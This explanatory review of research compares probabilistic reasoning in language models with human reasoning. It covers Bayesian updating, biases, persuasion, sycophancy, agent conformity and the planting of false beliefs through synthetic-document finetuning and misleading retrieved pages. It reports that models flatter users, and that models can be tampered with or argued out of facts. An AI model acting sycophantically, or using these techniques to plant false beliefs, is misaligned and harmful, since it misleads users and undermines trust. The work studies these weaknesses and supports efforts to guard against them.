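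*Bayesian Teaching Enables Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Qiu, Sha and colleagues, 2025) compared post-trained models with people. Each model or person acted as a travel agent for a simulated customer with hidden preferences about price, duration, stops and departure time. In each of five rounds, the agent recommended one of three flights and then learned which one the customer wanted. The study also included a program that applied Bayes' rule exactly, and its performance was the best achievable.

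| Travel agent | Accuracy after one round | Accuracy after five rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Program using Bayes' rule | 58% | 81% |
| Llama 3 70B, the best untrained model | 45% | 58% |
| People | 39% | 47% |
| GPT-4.1 Mini | 40% | 42% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 37% | 37% |
| Gemma 2 9B, trained to imitate the program | 57% | 76% |

A random choice would be right 33% of the time. People learned more from the later rounds than most models did, although the best models ended with higher scores than people. Google Research's *Teaching LLMs to reason like Bayesians* reports that untrained models often relied on simple rules, such as assuming that everyone wants the cheapest flight.

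Training helped most when the model imitated the program's guesses, including the wrong ones. Gemma reached only 61% accuracy when it learned from an assistant that always knew the right flight. The program's early guesses reflect the evidence available at that point, whereas the right answer may depend on preferences that nobody could have inferred yet. The benefit carried over to hotel recommendations and shopping for real products.

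Both people and models look better when researchers judge them by their own assumptions. *Large Language Models Exhibit Human-Like Bayesian Hypocrisy* (2026) repeated a 2019 study in which Cao and colleagues calculated each person's correct final credence from the probabilities they had given earlier. People, GPT-4o and Claude all deviated significantly from Bayes' rule but were broadly accurate.

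### The martingale test

Bayes' rule also implies that a person's current credence should equal the average of the credences they might hold after looking for the evidence, weighted by the chance of each. In the example of the 100 claims, a credence of 0.3 has a 38% chance of rising to 0.63, if the evidence turns up, and a 62% chance of falling to 6/62, or about 0.10, if it doesn't. The weighted average of the two outcomes is exactly 0.3. Someone who expects their credence to average 0.4 after looking for the evidence should already hold a credence of 0.4. Statisticians call a quantity with this property a martingale.

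If high credences regularly rise and low ones regularly fall, the reasoning is entrenching whatever it started with. He, Shirado and colleagues (2025), in *Martingale Score*, measured this by fitting a straight line through many questions:

change in credence = M × starting credence + constant

M should be zero. If M is 0.1, a credence that starts at 0.9 gains 0.04 more at each step of reasoning than one that starts at 0.5. The researchers tested six models from 2024 and 2025 on forecasts, contested opinions from an online debating forum, and decisions about whether a conference should accept a paper. GPT-4o read the models' written reasoning and estimated the credence expressed at each step.

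When a model reasoned alone, M was positive in 51 of 54 combinations of model, subject and instructions. It averaged 0.037 for forecasts and 0.103 for contested opinions. Telling models to think critically made little difference overall. When two copies of a model debated a forecasting question, 12 of the 18 scores were negative and none differed significantly from zero. Debate between opposing sides may therefore prevent some of the entrenchment.

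On forecasts, He and colleagues found that scores further from zero went with worse Brier scores. This counts against a more harmless explanation for a positive M, that a model's first sentences are more cautious than the information justifies and further reasoning predictably moves it towards certainty. If that were the cause, reasoning with a higher M should not be less accurate. The test covers only what a model does with information it already has, not how its answers change when a user argues with it.

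### Judging an argument by its conclusion

People often accept a bad argument because they agree with where it ends. Lampinen, Dasgupta and colleagues (2022), in *Language models show human-like content effects on reasoning tasks*, give this example:

- All students read. Some people who read also write essays. Therefore some students write essays.
- All students read. Some people who read are professors. Therefore some students are professors.

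Both arguments have the same form and both are invalid, because the readers in the second sentence may not be students. Yet people are much more likely to accept the first. In a 1983 study by Evans and colleagues, people accepted invalid arguments about 90% of the time when the conclusion was believable.

Lampinen and colleagues wrote new arguments and gave them to people and to several models, including GPT-3.5 and Google's PaLM 2. Both groups tended to call an argument valid if its conclusion was believable, whether or not the conclusion followed from the premises. Many of the same arguments were difficult for both.

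The researchers found a similar effect in the Wason selection task. Four cards show D, F, 3 and 7, and the rule is that a card with D on one side has 3 on the other. To test the rule, you must turn over D and 7, but many people choose D and 3. The task is easier with a realistic rule, such as that anyone drinking alcohol must be at least 21, with cards showing "beer", "soda", "25" and "16". Models also did better with realistic rules. They were generally more accurate than the human participants, whose overall score was no better than chance, but the content of the rule affected the models more.

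Later models have not clearly lost this weakness. *Understanding Syllogistic Reasoning in LLMs from Formal and Natural Language Perspectives* (2025) found a significant bias towards believable conclusions in most of the models it tested. One explanation, from a study by Kim and colleagues cited in *UFAL-CUNI at SemEval-2026 Task 11* (2026), is that models do learn ways of reasoning that don't depend on content, but these are entangled with their knowledge of the world.

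### Conjunction, anchoring and framing

The best-known error in judging probability is the conjunction fallacy, which Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman described in a 1983 study. The study describes a woman named Linda, who is 31, outspoken and bright, and who cared deeply about discrimination as a student. People tend to judge it more probable that she is a bank teller and active in the feminist movement than that she is a bank teller. The first can't be more probable than the second, because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller.

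Newer models seem to make this error less often than people do. *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments* (2026) reports a study by Imannezhad and colleagues that found it in 18.8% of GPT-5's judgements and 58.5% of people's. Potash's results suggest that some models still make a subtler form of the error. Claude Haiku 5.5 tended to give combined claims a higher probability than its other answers implied, while Gemini 3.8 Flash tended to give them a lower one.

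Anchoring is the tendency for an irrelevant number (the anchor) to pull an estimate towards it. People who are asked whether a river is longer than 5,000 kilometres will usually guess a greater length than people who are asked whether it is longer than 500. *The Long Road to the Same Answer* (Kraishan, 2026) tested six biases in four families of models and varied how long the models could reason. Anchoring was the only bias that ran in the same direction as in people. The effect was very large, at 1.89 standard deviations, and longer reasoning didn't reduce it. Telling the model to restate the anchor before answering lowered the effect on all five anchoring questions, though five questions are too few to rule out chance.

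Other evidence on anchoring is mixed. *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments* cites two 2025 studies in which reasoning models were less susceptible to it, and a 2026 study by Lou and Sun in which it persisted in stronger GPT models. The safest conclusion is that models share this error with people and that only some newer models have reduced it.

A framing effect is a change in choice caused by describing the same outcome differently. If a disease threatens 600 people, "200 will be saved" and "400 will die" describe the same result, but people take more risks when it is described as deaths. *CogBias* (2026) cites two 2024 studies that found effects of similar size in models, sometimes larger in those trained to follow instructions. Kraishan later found no framing effect in the human direction. Newer models may no longer make this error, but this is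 uncertain because the studies used different questions.

### Whether models have memorised the puzzles

The Linda problem appears in many textbooks and web pages, usually with the answer, so a model that gets it right may be remembering the answer. Testing the model on altered versions can help show whether it is. *Are AI Decision Models Biased?* (2026) tested Jev, an AI system that chooses between options and gives each a probability. Jev answered the original problem correctly in all 500 attempts, but got an edited version with the same logic wrong in all 500. Its perfect score on the original was therefore not evidence that it understood the rule. Because the edited attempts all used the same question, they don't show how often Jev commits the conjunction fallacy in general.

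Memory can also cause errors. *Frontier LLMs Still Struggle with Simple Reasoning Tasks* (2025) altered famous puzzles to make them trivial. Its version of the Linda problem gives away the answer by stating that Linda is active in the feminist movement, then asking whether it is more probable that she is a bank teller or that she is active in that movement. Yet the paper lists the response of OpenAI's o1 among its examples of answers corrupted by memory of the original puzzle. This kind of error is largely peculiar to models. A psychology student might make it too, but most people haven't read enough puzzles to mistake a new question for an old one so often.

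*Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) reworded questions from MMLU, a widely used multiple-choice exam for models, and found that most of the six models tested became less accurate. When the questions referred to their subject indirectly, accuracy in law and ethics fell by an average of 20 percentage points.

Memorisation can't explain all the similarities between models and people. Lampinen and colleagues wrote new arguments for their tests, and Zhu and Griffiths found the human pattern only by combining answers to many separate questions, none of which is a known puzzle. These two results are better evidence of shared errors than any score on the Linda problem. Likewise, GPT-5's advantage over people on the conjunction fallacy is convincing only to the extent that the questions were new to it.

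### What inconsistency shows about belief

On the behavioural view, a person or model that gives inconsistent answers can still have a credence, but a less precise one. Someone who gives a claim 0.6 and its negation 0.5 has a credence between 0.5 and 0.6, which is enough to predict most of her bets. A model whose answers differ by only 2 percentage points allows a closer estimate. For a fair comparison, researchers should space the related questions far apart among other questions when testing people, because people remember their earlier answers and might correct a contradiction.

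Researchers who look for belief inside a model want its internal representations to be coherent, and they may be coherent even when its answers are not. Both psychological theories of why probability judgments are pulled towards the middle assume that people have coherent underlying probabilities, which become distorted in the process of answering. If the same is true of models, a probe might find more coherence in the representations than in the answers. Zhu and Griffiths examined only answers, so they did not test this possibility.

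Contradictory answers are only weak evidence that a model has no beliefs, because people contradict themselves in the same pattern. Coherent answers are equally weak evidence that it has them, because a calculator would pass Potash's easiest questions. Whether a model's contradictions are stable is more informative. GLM's shifting answers fit the sceptics' description of a respondent with no settled opinion. Gemini's persistent contradictions look more like the mistakes of a person who holds two opinions and has never compared them.

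## How far argument and social pressure change a model's answers

A model with coherent credences can still abandon a correct one when a user objects. In experiments from 2023 to 2026, models often gave up correct answers when someone argued for a false one. Newer models tend to resist longer. None of these experiments put people through the same conversations, so it is still unclear whether models give way more easily than people do.

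### Harmful and helpful changes

The share of answers that a respondent changes under pressure means little by itself, because some changes may be corrections. Researchers need to count changes from right to wrong separately from changes from wrong to right.

Suppose a respondent answers 100 yes-or-no questions and gets 70 right. Someone then asks "Are you sure?" after every answer, and the respondent changes 14 right answers to wrong ones and 6 wrong answers to right ones. Accuracy falls to 62%. The respondent changed 20% of its right answers (14 of 70) and 20% of its wrong ones (6 of 30), so whether an answer was right made no difference to how often it changed. Accuracy fell because the respondent started with more right answers than wrong ones.

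The change in accuracy can be just as misleading. If the respondent had started with 30 right answers and again changed 20% of both its right and its wrong answers, it would have lost 6 right answers and gained 14. Its accuracy would have risen to 38%, although it was no better at telling which answers needed changing. A respondent that used the second look well might change 10% of its right answers and 40% of its wrong ones. If it started with 70 right answers, it would finish with 75.

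Most persuasion experiments on models start with correct answers and present arguments only for false ones, so they record only harmful changes. A model that never changes its answer can therefore score as well as one that judges arguments well.

### Arguing for a falsehood

In *The Earth is Flat because*, Xu, Lin and colleagues (2023) tested five models, including GPT-4, on simple factual questions. One question was which biblical character ended up inside a whale. The answer is Jonah, but the researchers had GPT-4 write arguments for Noah. In a "logical" argument, GPT-4 claimed that the only whale able to swallow a man had died out by Jonah's time. Another argument came from a supposed expert in biblical languages, and a third appealed to emotion. The researchers first gave each model the false answer alone, then up to three messages that either repeated it or argued for it.

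After each message, the researchers asked the original question again and left that question and its answer out of the conversation's history. They did this because a model may agree with a message out of politeness and still give the right answer when asked directly.

Stating the falsehood without argument changed between 4% and 63% of right answers, depending on the model. After four messages, GPT-4 had lost 20.7% of its right answers, ChatGPT 50.1% and the small Llama 2 7B 78.2%. GPT-4 was swayed by arguments for the falsehood but hardly by repetition of it. Across models and question sets, logical arguments were the most effective kind in 15 of 20 cases. Some of these changes may have been reasonable, since a model that can't check a claim has been given what looks like evidence for it. Repeating a claim adds no evidence, so the weaker models' response to repetition is harder to justify.

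In *Vulnerability of LLMs' Stated Beliefs?*, Huang, Kwak and An (2026) repeated this test on six models and tracked when each answer changed. The questions covered general knowledge, medical research and whether a statement was hateful. The researchers scored resistance as the percentage of questions on which the model did not switch from a right answer to a wrong one within four messages. GPT-4o mini averaged 71.7%, Qwen 2.5 7B 49.3%, Qwen 2.5 72B 32.5%, Llama 3.3 70B 21.7%, Mistral 7B 19.7% and Llama 3.2 3B 3.5%. A question that the model got wrong at the start also counts as resistance, so these scores may understate how easily the weakest models were persuaded.

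Larger models were not always harder to persuade, as the two Qwen models show. Resistance was lowest on medical questions, averaging 18.0%, compared with 43.5% on general knowledge. The researchers kept only questions that GPT-4o answered with at least 95% confidence, but the models they tested may have been less sure of the medical ones. Llama 3.2 3B made 82.5% of its changes after the first message.

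No style of persuasion worked on every model. Telling GPT-4o mini that it had low self-esteem lowered its resistance by 19 points on average. Politer wording, which can make people easier to persuade, raised Llama 3.2 3B's resistance on general knowledge from 4.3% to 23.5%.

### Asking for confidence during an argument

Huang and colleagues also had the models rate their confidence from 0 to 5 with every answer. Psychologists have found that people who repeatedly express an attitude hold on to it more firmly. But asking the models for these ratings lowered their average resistance in 12 of the 18 combinations of model and subject. GPT-4o mini's resistance fell by 18.7 points on average, but Mistral 7B became much more resistant on general knowledge and medicine.

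Asking a model to state its confidence can change how firmly it holds its answer, which complicates comparisons with people that rely on stated confidence. The confidence ratings were still informative. They usually fell over several messages before the answer changed, so a developer could use such a fall as a warning that the answer may change.

### Defences against persuasion

The researchers tried two defences: instructing models to keep correct answers when faced with persuasive arguments, and fine-tuning, or further training, each model on 400 examples of questions where persuasion had succeeded. The table gives the percentage of answers that models kept after persuasion. The starting figures differ from those above because the researchers used questions on which models had already been persuaded under some conditions.

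| Model | No defence | Instruction | Fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 60.1% | 95.0% | 98.6% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 39.2% | 41.8% | 41.4% |
| Mistral 7B | 35.7% | 72.1% | 79.3% |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 33.1% | 59.5% | 63.1% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 13.1% | 39.2% | 13.7% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 9.1% | 24.5% | 11.5% |

A one-line instruction did nearly as well as fine-tuning for GPT-4o mini and better for both Llama models. But a model can't maintain only its correct answers unless it can distinguish them from its wrong ones. It may follow the instruction by never changing an answer. Huang and colleagues did not test whether the defended models would still change a wrong answer when given a sound correction. In the invented case, a respondent that never changed an answer would stay at 70% accuracy, which is better than 62% but worse than the 75% it could reach by reconsidering well.

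### Giving up plain facts

Sokol, Ganapini and Chawla (2026), in *Do LLMs have core beliefs?*, chose facts that most people would not seriously reconsider: that 2 + 2 = 4, that the Earth is round, that evolution is true, that the Moon landings happened and that Madrid is the capital of Spain. They challenged these facts in conversations with eight models available in October 2025 and eight successors available in February 2026, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2. The user offered no evidence against the facts, but appealed to friendship and trust in some messages and argued in others that a model has only statistical patterns from its training and so can't really know anything.

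Every model eventually gave way, and the 2025 models typically did so within three to eight turns. One DeepSeek model said that the Earth is flat after the user presented agreement as a sign of trust. Many of the 2026 models resisted such appeals but still gave way to philosophical arguments. They conceded that their confidence was only a product of training, applied this to the fact in question, and then retracted the fact.

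That argument is a poor reason to doubt the shape of the Earth in particular, because it applies equally to everything the model says, including its claim that it might be wrong. A model could accept the general point and still say that the Earth is round.

The test was designed to find failures, so it can't show how often they happen. For each fact, a model faced 20 challenges in each of five conversations, and a single failure counted as giving way. A model with an independent 3% chance of failing each of these 100 challenges would have a 95% chance of failing at least once. Sokol and colleagues also counted a model as giving way if it suspended judgement without accepting the falsehood. The result shows that no model was completely secure, but not that an ordinary user could easily persuade one to abandon an arithmetic fact.

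It is also unclear why the newer models did better. OpenAI and Anthropic have described efforts to make their models defer less to users, but the experiment can't show whether those efforts caused the improvement. Models trained against familiar kinds of pressure might still fail against new ones.

### Taking advice

To test whether a respondent gives advice the right weight, researchers need to know how good the advice is. In *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change*, Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025) asked a model which of two latitudes belonged to a city, then told it what another model had answered and how often that model was right, from 50% to 100% of the time. The researchers invented this adviser, so they could choose whether it agreed with the model. They measured the model's confidence using adjusted token probabilities.

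Bayes' rule gives the correct response. Suppose a model is 80% confident in answer B, and an adviser who is right 70% of the time chooses A. The model's confidence in B should become:

(0.8 × 0.3) / (0.8 × 0.3 + 0.2 × 0.7) = 0.63

The model should be less sure but keep its answer. More generally, when there are two options, it should switch only if the adviser's accuracy is higher than its own confidence.

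Google's Gemma 3 12B, the main model in the study, switched answers too readily when the researchers hid its first answer from it. After opposing advice, its confidence fell on average 2.58 times as much as Bayes' rule required, but after supporting advice it rose only about 1.1 times as much as required. In the example, a fall 2.58 times as large as required would take its confidence in B from 80% to 37%, and it would switch to A.

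| Adviser's accuracy | Should switch if confidence is below | Usually switched if confidence was below |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 77% |
| 60% | 60% | 92% |
| 70% | 70% | 96% |

The first row shows the clearest error. The model had been told that the adviser was right half the time on a question with two options, which is no better than a coin flip, but it still usually switched its answer when its own confidence was below 77%.

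When the model could see its first answer, it switched 39.2% of the time after opposing advice, compared with 85.0% when the answer was hidden. Without any advice, it never changed an answer it could see, and seeing the answer raised its confidence without giving it any new information. The effect disappeared when the researchers said that the first answer had come from a different model. This fits Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues' finding that models rate an option as more likely to be correct when it appears as their own answer.

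Kumaran and colleagues checked whether the model was merely copying the visible answer. They gave it an easy question about which of two numbers was even and inserted a wrong first answer. The model changed the inserted answer 74.5% of the time, compared with 8.8% when the visible answer was its own, so it was still using the question. GPT-4o also tended to stick to visible answers and gave too much weight to opposing advice.

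Psychologists usually find that people give advice too little weight and stay too close to their own first estimates. The models seem to do the reverse with opposing advice when their first answer is hidden. People remember what they said, so the condition in which the model can see its first answer is closer to their situation. In that condition, opposing advice left Gemma about 9 points more confident in its first answer than Bayes' rule allowed, so it erred in the same direction as people usually do. Its tendency to keep its own answer slightly outweighed its overreaction to the advice. The experiment included no people, and because people can't forget an answer on request, researchers can't use the hidden condition to test whether they have the same two opposing tendencies.

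### Sycophancy

Sycophancy means moving an answer towards what the user appears to want, without new evidence. It only partly overlaps with the response to advice. A sycophantic model should overweight both agreement and criticism, but Gemma greatly overweighted only criticism. The advice in that experiment also came from another model, not the user.

Training on human approval can produce sycophancy. Raters compare two answers to the same message, and developers train a preference model to predict which one the raters will prefer. They then train the assistant to produce answers that the preference model scores highly. If raters tend to favour answers that agree with them, this training rewards the assistant for agreeing with users even when they are wrong.

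Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, found sycophancy in all five assistants they tested, across four kinds of writing task. In existing data on human preferences, raters were more likely to prefer an answer that matched the user's views. Both people and preference models sometimes chose a convincingly written sycophantic answer over a correct one. Training to score higher on preference models sometimes made answers less truthful.

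The problem became public in April 2025, when OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o within days because it had made the model too flattering and agreeable. The company said it had relied too much on users' short-term feedback, having found that approval was a poor guide to a good answer. The episode doesn't show how much each part of the training contributed to the model's behavior.

Later work suggests that raters prefer agreement less strongly than this history might imply. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, point out that agreement is often appropriate because the user is right. They used an automated grader to judge both the user's claim and how far each answer supported it. On a sample of 299 cases, the grader matched the majority of human judges 92% of the time.

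The table shows how often raters preferred the more agreeable answer minus how often they preferred the less agreeable one, in percentage points. HH-RLHF contains ratings by paid workers, Chatbot Arena contains votes by users of a public website, and Community Alignment contains ratings from five countries.

| Collection | All claims | Valid factual claims | Invalid moral or interpersonal claims |
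|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | +10.6 | +14.5 | +3.4 |
| Chatbot Arena | +8.6 | +14.2 | +23.4 |
| Community Alignment | +1.5 | +4.1 | −2.3 |

In all three collections, the preferred answer was most often just as agreeable as the other one. For invalid moral claims, Chatbot Arena users rewarded agreement, but the raters in Community Alignment slightly preferred less agreeable answers. Whether people reward agreement therefore depends partly on where the ratings come from. These figures don't rule out Sharma and colleagues' explanation. If most claims in the data are valid, a model may still learn the simpler rule that agreeing with users earns a reward.

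Training with an automated judge can make a model more sycophantic. Bhattacharjee and colleagues trained a small Llama model with rewards from a judge told to value qualities such as supportiveness and social harmony. It agreed inappropriately about 3 percentage points more often than versions trained with a judge told to play those qualities down. The researchers had selected values likely to make a judge favour sycophantic answers. Values chosen at random increased inappropriate agreement in some cases and reduced it in others.

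Information about the user had a larger effect. In tests of 14 models, placing a profile of the user directly before the question raised inappropriate agreement by 7 points on average. An earlier conversation also raised it, even one with a different user, while a long analytical text slightly lowered it. A model tested without user history may therefore look less sycophantic than the same model in a product that stores information about its users.

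### Pressure from a group

In the 1950s, the psychologist Solomon Asch asked people which of three lines matched another in length. The others in the room were working for Asch and sometimes all gave the same wrong answer. Many participants went along with them at least once, although people rarely made such mistakes when they answered alone. Three people giving the wrong answer had much more influence than one.

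In *The Effect of Belief Boxes and Open-mindedness on Persuasion*, Bilgin, Sami and colleagues (2025) tested whether group size affects how often AI agents (models given a role and a task) change their beliefs. They wrote a belief and its strength, from 1 to 5, into each agent's prompt. In the first test, one agent started with the right answer to an exam question from MMLU, and its peers all defended the same wrong answer for four rounds. The second test used ethical cases, where the side that had won an earlier debate counted as "right". The table shows how often the lone agent changed its belief.

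| Model | MMLU, one peer | MMLU, three peers | Ethics, one peer | Ethics, four peers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 18.4% | 15.0% | 15.2% | 8.3% |
| Phi-4 | 18.0% | 15.4% | 35.2% | 47.0% |
| GPT-4o mini | 3.2% | 0.6% | 0% | 0.8% |

Larger groups clearly had more influence only on Phi-4 in the ethical cases, though Bilgin and colleagues interpret the results as support for their hypothesis that group size affects belief change. On MMLU, three peers changed fewer answers than one did, the opposite of Asch's result. The evidence is mixed, since the researchers also cite a 2025 study by Weng and colleagues in which agents conformed more as the majority grew.

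The beliefs in this experiment also came from the prompt. An agent told both to hold a belief very strongly and to be very open-minded has conflicting instructions, and its answer partly reflects how it resolves them. Asch's participants relied on their own eyes, and the people around them gave answers but no arguments. The two experiments have little in common beyond one respondent facing a group.

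### Cascades among agents

In a network, an agent can pass on a claim to others who never met the original persuader. *Belief Cascades Drive Persuasion in LLM Agent Networks* (2026) simulated this with networks of 18 to 42 agents, connected like real Twitter accounts. In 4,400 runs with four models from OpenAI and Google, agents read, wrote and shared posts for ten rounds. In each run, either one persuader argued for a policy or two argued for opposite sides. After each round, the researchers measured each remaining agent's stance on a scale from 0 to 1.

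When two persuaders competed, reading their posts directly was associated with a total shift of 0.16 to 0.32 towards the author's side over a run. For posts that other agents had relayed, the shift was about a tenth as large. It was 0.015 to 0.053 for relayed posts from the side opposing the policy, and less consistent for those from the other side. With only one persuader, neither direct nor relayed posts were consistently associated with agents' stances in the next round, though agents generally moved towards the persuader over the whole run. These associations don't establish that the posts caused the shifts.

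Agents announced a reversal in fewer than 1 in 500 messages, although their measured stances moved much more, so someone who read only the conversation would miss most of the change.

With competing persuaders, the agents' average stances ended close to what the same model preferred without any discussion. Forty agents running on one model share its starting tendencies, so their agreement may reflect the model's default opinion more than the quality of the debate. The experiment can't show whether discussion brought the agents closer to the truth, since policy questions have no answer key. The researchers also didn't check the results against human networks.

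### Comparing models with people

None of these experiments gave people and models the same task. The studies of human advice-taking and conformity used different questions and sources of pressure from the model studies, and their participants might have been embarrassed to disagree. The human studies show that people have similar weaknesses, but they don't establish whether people or models are more easily swayed.

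Sokol and colleagues suggest going further with a matched study in which people and models follow the same script. They expect that people would more often keep believing the fact while admitting that they couldn't answer the argument. They also expect the arguments that succeed to vary more from person to person. A good version of this study would include as many arguments for true answers as for false ones, so that both helpful and harmful changes could appear. It would also need a way to tell sincere changes of mind from politeness, because people may agree with a stranger to end an argument.

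Models can also persuade people. *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies* (2026) considers why a model might persuade people of falsehoods as easily as it corrects their false beliefs. True claims should have an advantage because more good evidence supports them, but a persuader who ignores the truth can invent whatever evidence would be most convincing. The paper's main finding, given in its title, means that this advantage doesn't reliably protect people. We can't tell from this whether people or models are easier to mislead, because the models in the other experiments faced different claims and persuaders.

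Persuasion can also last longer in people than in models. A conversation doesn't change the numbers that make up a model, so a model that has just been persuaded that the Earth is flat will normally reject the claim again in a new conversation. A person who changes their mind may still hold the new belief next week and repeat it to others. A model's new answer can outlast the conversation only if something carries it forward, such as a stored user profile, a post that other agents read, or later training on the conversation.

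## How false information in training data and sources becomes belief

A model can repeat a falsehood from its training data or from a document it reads while answering. In experiments from 2024 to 2026, models took up plausible falsehoods from both sources, but those learned in training persisted much better when challenged. People absorb falsehoods too, but the experiments on people differ so much from these that most comparisons between the two are only analogies.

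### Planting a false claim

To study how a model comes to believe something, it helps to know where the belief came from. Wang, Griffin and colleagues (2025), in *Modifying LLM Beliefs with Synthetic Document Finetuning*, therefore create the belief themselves, by training an existing model further on documents that treat a false claim as true:

1. They write a detailed description of a world in which the claim holds, for example one where bakers heat the oven to 450°F for a cake instead of 350°F.
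2. A language model lists kinds of document that might mention the claim, such as textbooks and news articles, then plans and writes many of each kind.
3. It revises the documents to make them more realistic and consistent with the description.
4. The researchers train the target model to predict these documents, just as it learned to predict ordinary text in its first stage of training.

On the behavioural view of belief, a model believes a claim if it behaves consistently with it in a wide range of contexts. Training a model to believe false claims could have practical uses, such as overwriting its knowledge of dangerous subjects with plausible errors.

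After training on 40,000 documents per claim, Claude 3.5 Haiku adopted many false claims but not the most absurd. One set of documents stated that gravity weakens with the cube of distance instead of the square. Doubling the distance between two bodies cuts their attraction to a quarter under the real law and to an eighth under the false one. The trained model used the false law to solve physics problems. But when researchers showed it descriptions of both laws and asked which was more likely to be true, it picked the real one. Using only one of these tests would have misled the researchers about what the model believed.

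### Three tests of depth

In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) designed tests to distinguish a claim that a model deeply holds from one it merely repeats.

- **Use in related reasoning.** A model trained on the cake claim had to do things like write code for a smart oven or estimate a bakery's maintenance budget, which depends on how fast hotter ovens wear out.
- **Survival under challenge.** The researchers told models that they had just been trained on something false and should reason from first principles. They also asked models to find the error in a text containing the claim, and had a second model argue against it for four turns.
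- **Resemblance to real knowledge.** Probes trained on ordinary true and false statements classified the planted claim and the fact it replaced.

Researchers planted 24 false claims in Llama 3.3 70B, one at a time, and compared three methods of planting them. The first was a prompt, the best of 20 that Claude had written to be as convincing as possible. The second was a direct edit to the parts of the network that link a subject to a fact about it. The third was training on synthetic documents.

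Direct editing did poorly on all the tests and often changed only one consequence of a claim. Prompted models used the claims in related reasoning, and the ordinary probes tended to classify the claims as true, but the models often gave them up when challenged. Only claims taught by training on documents usually passed all three tests, and the success of this method depended on how plausible the claim was.

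| Kind of false claim | Example | Result of training on documents |
|---|---|---|
| Event after the model's original training data ended | Indonesia withdrew its application to join BRICS in January 2025 | Survived challenge; even a stricter probe could not detect it |
| Earlier event | Dustin Johnson rejected a move to LIV Golf in 2022 | Survived challenge; the stricter probe missed three of five |
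| Subtle technical error | Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane | Mostly survived challenge; the stricter probe detected it |
| Contradiction of basic knowledge | Gravity follows an inverse cube law | Often gave way; the stricter probe detected it |

The first row is weaker evidence than it looks. The researchers had picked surprising real events and planted versions in which they didn't happen, so the untrained model often already gave the false version a higher probability. Across all 24 claims, the probability that the untrained model gave the false option in a multiple-choice question accounted for nearly 60% of the variation in success on most measures. The model's rating of the claim's plausibility predicted success less well.

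Longer reasoning didn't help Qwen3-32B, a reasoning model, recover the truth after Slocum and colleagues planted six false claims in it. They had it think critically for up to about 1,200 tokens, and it changed sides while reasoning at most 10% of the time. In one case it noted that 350°F is common advice for cakes and still settled on 450°F. The researchers suggest that training may not have taught models to question their firmly held beliefs, in which case later models could do better.

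### What a stricter probe detects

An ordinary truth probe learns from statements that nobody planted, so it may miss a difference between planted claims and real knowledge. For a stricter test, Slocum and colleagues planted 20 false and 20 true claims in a smaller Llama model and also used 20 subjects where they planted nothing. They trained probes to separate true from false statements in 59 of these 60 subjects, then tested them on the remaining one. The planted true claims guard against a probe that only detects whether a claim was recently trained into the model.

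These probes caught most of the planted falsehoods. The model may still have registered them as false, or the probes may have picked up traces of the synthetic documents' style, which used words of surprise more often than ordinary web pages do. The trained models also showed this emphasis on surprise in conversation, often naming the planted claim when asked whether they had any surprising beliefs.

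### How much false text is enough

Models typically came to believe the planted claims after training on 2,000 to 10,000 documents, or one to five million tokens, and more documents helped instill absurd claims. Training on paraphrases of a single description worked about as well as training on varied documents when the questions were direct, but varied documents worked much better when the questions required the model to reason from the claim.

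Slocum and colleagues rewrote the documents to cite famous institutions, invented ones or none, and the models believed the claims to about the same degree in each case. Even labeling a document as false in a preface weakened belief only in the absurd claims. Developers therefore can't rely on such a warning to keep a model from believing false text in its training data.

Half of the text in each run was about one claim, and the other half was ordinary web text, so the results don't show what a few false pages do among the trillions of tokens in a model's first stage of training. The runs are more like deliberate tampering with a finished model. Han, Nebelung and colleagues (2024) report in *Medical large language models are susceptible to targeted misinformation attacks* that medical models are vulnerable to such tampering.

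Training a model on a false claim can also change its other beliefs. In *What happens when you train models on false facts*, a model with 3 billion parameters adjusted related beliefs in the expected direction but also changed unrelated ones. A model with 8 billion parameters left unrelated beliefs largely unchanged but didn't always adjust the related ones. In *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, Sutradhar and Roger (2026) found that after training on documents about one false claim, a model with 8 billion parameters became worse at telling real things from invented ones, such as a made-up river, though its scores on general tests held steady.

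### Whether a planted claim is a belief

Slocum and colleagues tested a simple version of the idea that the trained model is playing a character who believes the claim. They told a model that hadn't been trained on the documents to pretend that the claim was true. It did well on direct questions but much worse when they also told it to scrutinise its reasoning, whereas the models trained on the documents barely changed. So the trained models weren't pretending in the way that a model does on request.

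*Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) points out, however, that researchers have to check for a planted belief with much the same methods as for any other, so doubts about role-play and context-dependent answers apply to both. *How can you tell if you've instilled a false belief*, which repeated some of Wang and colleagues' experiments, concludes that models have a collection of belief-like tendencies instead of crisp beliefs. The gravity example fits this description well. Schwitzgebel's belief* allows for such mixed cases, which a yes-or-no verdict would hide.

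### When a document contradicts what a model has learned

Assistants that search the web are constantly exposed to false information by the second route, because some of the pages they read are wrong. *ClashEval* (Wu, Wu and Zou, 2024) tested how six models of the time responded to wrong pages. It used 1,294 questions about drug doses, news, sports records, dates, names and places, asked first without a document and then with one whose answer had often been altered. The table covers the cases in which either the model's first answer or the document was right, but not both.

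| Model | Adopted a false document over its own right answer | Kept its own right answer | Adopted a correct document over its own wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus | 31% | 59% | 90% |
| Claude Sonnet | 40% | 44% | 88% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 49% | 39% | 86% |
| Llama 3 | 53% | 21% | 79% |
| GPT-4o | 61% | 33% | 90% |
| GPT-3.5 | 63% | 24% | 84% |

The remaining answers matched neither source. GPT-4o and Claude Opus accepted correct documents equally often, but GPT-4o accepted false ones twice as often as Opus. Opus was therefore better at telling correct documents from false ones, not just more reluctant to follow documents in general.

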